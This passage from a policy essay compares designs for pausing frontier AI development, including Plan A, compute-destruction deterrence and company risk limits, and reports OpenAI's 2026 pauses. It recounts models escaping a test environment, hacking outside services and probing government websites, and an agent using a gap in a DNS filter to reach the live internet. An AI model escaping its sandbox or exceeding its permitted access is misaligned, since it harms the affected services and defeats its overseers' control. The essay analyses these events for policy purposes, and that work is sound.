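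The move to the second stage depends on working verification, and the pause in the third depends on a level of capability. The fourth requires a judgment about safety, so 2040 is a guess about when people will be satisfied, not an expiry date. The pause could continue indefinitely if alignment remained unsolved, according to the summary of *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, 80,000 Hours' interview with project leader Daniel Kokotajlo.

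The project doubts that it could last that long. International agreements tend to break down. A country that had hidden the remaining 1.5% of the chips might also build a dangerous AI with them after a little more than a decade, and better technology would eventually make even small secret projects dangerous. These are reasons to finish within a decade or two, whether or not the research has succeeded by then. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a mostly favourable review, notes that the project seems careful not to say that the final handover would be wise.

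Supporters of Plan A are partly right when they claim that it has an exit plan and that a complete halt, like the one in the MIRI draft, does not. Plan A describes how people would use the time, with contained AIs doing most of the research needed to end the pause. The MIRI researchers are much less willing to build such AIs, and their draft would restrict some of the work. But Plan A sets no standard of evidence for deciding that the AIs are aligned and names no one to make that decision, whereas the MIRI draft at least has a council and a voting rule.

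*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* makes a broader version of this criticism. In one episode of the scenario, a Chinese company finds a promising way for AIs to keep learning after their release. Chinese regulators think it is fine, but American regulators want to ban it. The two presidents bargain, threaten and yell at each other until China agrees to a ban in both countries. The critic argues that international agreements are supposed to replace this sort of contest with a procedure, and that neither government would want to sign an agreement without one. Any procedure acceptable to Washington might be unacceptable to Beijing.

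One author replied that the team had debated how much structure to include, and that research transparency would be a big improvement even if governments had to settle disputes case by case. That may be true, but it leaves open how the pause would end. If the US thought the AIs were ready in 2040 and China did not, the two would have to bargain again.

Plan A also has an unusually large overhang. According to Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, the deal would pause software progress from about 2030 while the world kept building chips. Total compute would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040, so if the deal then collapsed, developers could resume with about 10,000 times as much compute as when the pause began.

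The AI Futures Project proposes "mutually assured compute destruction". Each country would build its new data centres where its rival could easily seize them, with China's in Canada and America's in Mongolia, or would give the rival a switch to disable them. If the deal broke down, both countries would lose their new chips. This is meant to work like nuclear deterrence. But radar can detect missiles, whereas the warning that a rival is racing towards superintelligence might come from a panel of experts who disagreed. A country might also destroy its rival's chips for reasons unrelated to AI safety, especially if its own economy depended less on chips.

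The authors estimate a 5% to 20% chance that governments adopt something like Plan A, and Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if they do. In September, President Trump agreed with President Xi to share information on AI dangers but then told reporters that the US would not be "putting on brakes" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

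### What OpenAI paused in 2026

OpenAI's pauses are the only recent ones at a frontier developer that outsiders can examine in any detail. In July, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of five services, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused some training for two weeks, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). For the latest models it intended to release, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. Smaller training runs, other research and product work continued.

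Some of the work stayed on hold after the two weeks. OpenAI was particularly worried about GPT-6 Astra, which it thought might reach a critical level of hacking ability. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that many Astra workloads would restart only after OpenAI had moved them to more secure environments. OpenAI also extended its monitoring, using software that checks a model's internal activity at every step and passes suspicious cases to automated investigators.

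OpenAI also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run so that it could use smaller runs to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding", as quoted by thenote.app. OpenAI did not announce how much evidence would be enough, so nobody could check whether this condition had been met, whereas an outside inspector could check whether a workload had moved to a secure environment.

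On 20 September, about a month after the August announcement, a model got out again. An agent in a training run was supposed to be searching a stored copy of the web. It found a gap in the filter on the Domain Name System, which translates website names into network addresses, and used that gap to reach a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and later paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any use of them that involved tools, as IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports.

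Before restarting, OpenAI required itself to confirm that it had closed the gap and to carry out more adversarial testing of the system. The company said its safety case had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. Finding that an assumption in a safety case is false is a fairly good trigger for a pause, because the case no longer supports continuing and nobody has to prove that a catastrophe is likely.

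The wider halt began about five days after the escape. Condon reports that it came hours after OpenAI disclosed, on Friday 25 September, that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" in place. That condition depends on the company's own confidence, so it is harder to check than a repair to a filter.

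OpenAI decided when to stop training, what to check and whether it had passed. No outside body appears to have verified that the training stopped or that the new safeguards worked, though outsiders could confirm other parts of OpenAI's account. The Securities and Exchange Commission said that OpenAI's agents had not accessed any of the agency's nonpublic information. Transluce, an AI evaluator, reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried to hack a Department of Education website, but OpenAI had not confirmed this. According to IFP, neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act would have required OpenAI to disclose the July break-in.

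The September escape also exposed a weakness in OpenAI's first review. In August the company had strengthened and attacked its own research environments but missed a gap that a model found a few weeks later. Fixing the known gap was necessary, but it provided little evidence of how many others remained. OpenAI seems to accept this, since it expects to need to "hit pause" again.

### Limits agreed between companies

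A company that pauses alone may fall behind its rivals. The AI Futures Project suggests that companies could instead agree on a maximum level of risk. If they all trusted the same risk assessments, each could slow down a little in response to the others. The project calls this arrangement very fragile, because any company that broke it could restart the race.

The companies would also be limiting themselves, whereas the regulator in Koh and Sanguanmoo's model wants what society wants. If the evidence was unclear, competitors would find it hard to keep to their limits once one of them was convinced that its safeguards were good enough.

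Companies could agree to limit capability instead of risk, but they would need a way to measure it. One simple measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If *p* is the probability that the model gave to each word that actually came next, then:

perplexity = e^(−average of ln *p*)

Lower perplexity is better. A model that always gave the correct next word a probability of 80% would have a perplexity of 1.25, and one that always gave it 50% would have a perplexity of 2. Perplexity takes little computation to measure, and nobody has to write new exam questions as models improve.

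However, perplexity would be easy to game. A developer could lower the probability a model assigns to its top-ranked word, say from 80% to 50%, without changing which word ranks first. This would worsen the model's perplexity but might hardly change its usefulness.

A limit on perplexity alone would also push developers towards more reinforcement learning. That kind of training can make a model much better at completing tasks without making it better at predicting text, so the limit would barely restrict it. OpenAI was worried enough about such training to pause it in August.

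### Comparing the designs

Most of these designs specify how a restriction starts in more detail than how it ends. Where the end depends on safety, they usually leave open who decides and how much evidence is enough. The nine-month rule has the clearest exit because it depends only on a model's age, but this also means an unsafe model would become available on schedule.

| Design | Trigger | Default when evidence is unclear | Exit |
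|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional pause, 2023 | A model does too well on a test of dangerous abilities | Development continues before the trigger and stays stopped after it | Developer shows that the danger will not arise |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty, 2025 | Safety institutes find an unacceptable risk in a model above the compute threshold | Ambiguous | Not stated; presumably a better audit |
| If-then pacing, 2026 | Automated AI research crosses a risk threshold | No change | Not stated |
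| Stopgap pause | Government order | Pause continues | Another rule replaces it |
| Minimum compute shares | Government order, at the latest when AI automates software engineering | Shares stay as they are | None; officials adjust the shares |
| Older models for AI research | As for compute shares | The delay still applies | Automatic for each model after nine months |
| Monthly risk ceiling | Assessors' average estimate exceeds the limit | Depends on the assessors' estimates | Estimate falls below the limit |
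| Plan A | US–China agreement, then AI at the level of top experts | Pause continues if the agreement survives | Near-certainty that AIs are aligned; no named judge |
| OpenAI's September pause | A model reached the live internet | OpenAI decides | OpenAI's own repairs and tests |
| Voluntary limit between companies | Companies agree on a maximum level of risk | Depends on assessments that all of them trust | Any company can break the agreement |
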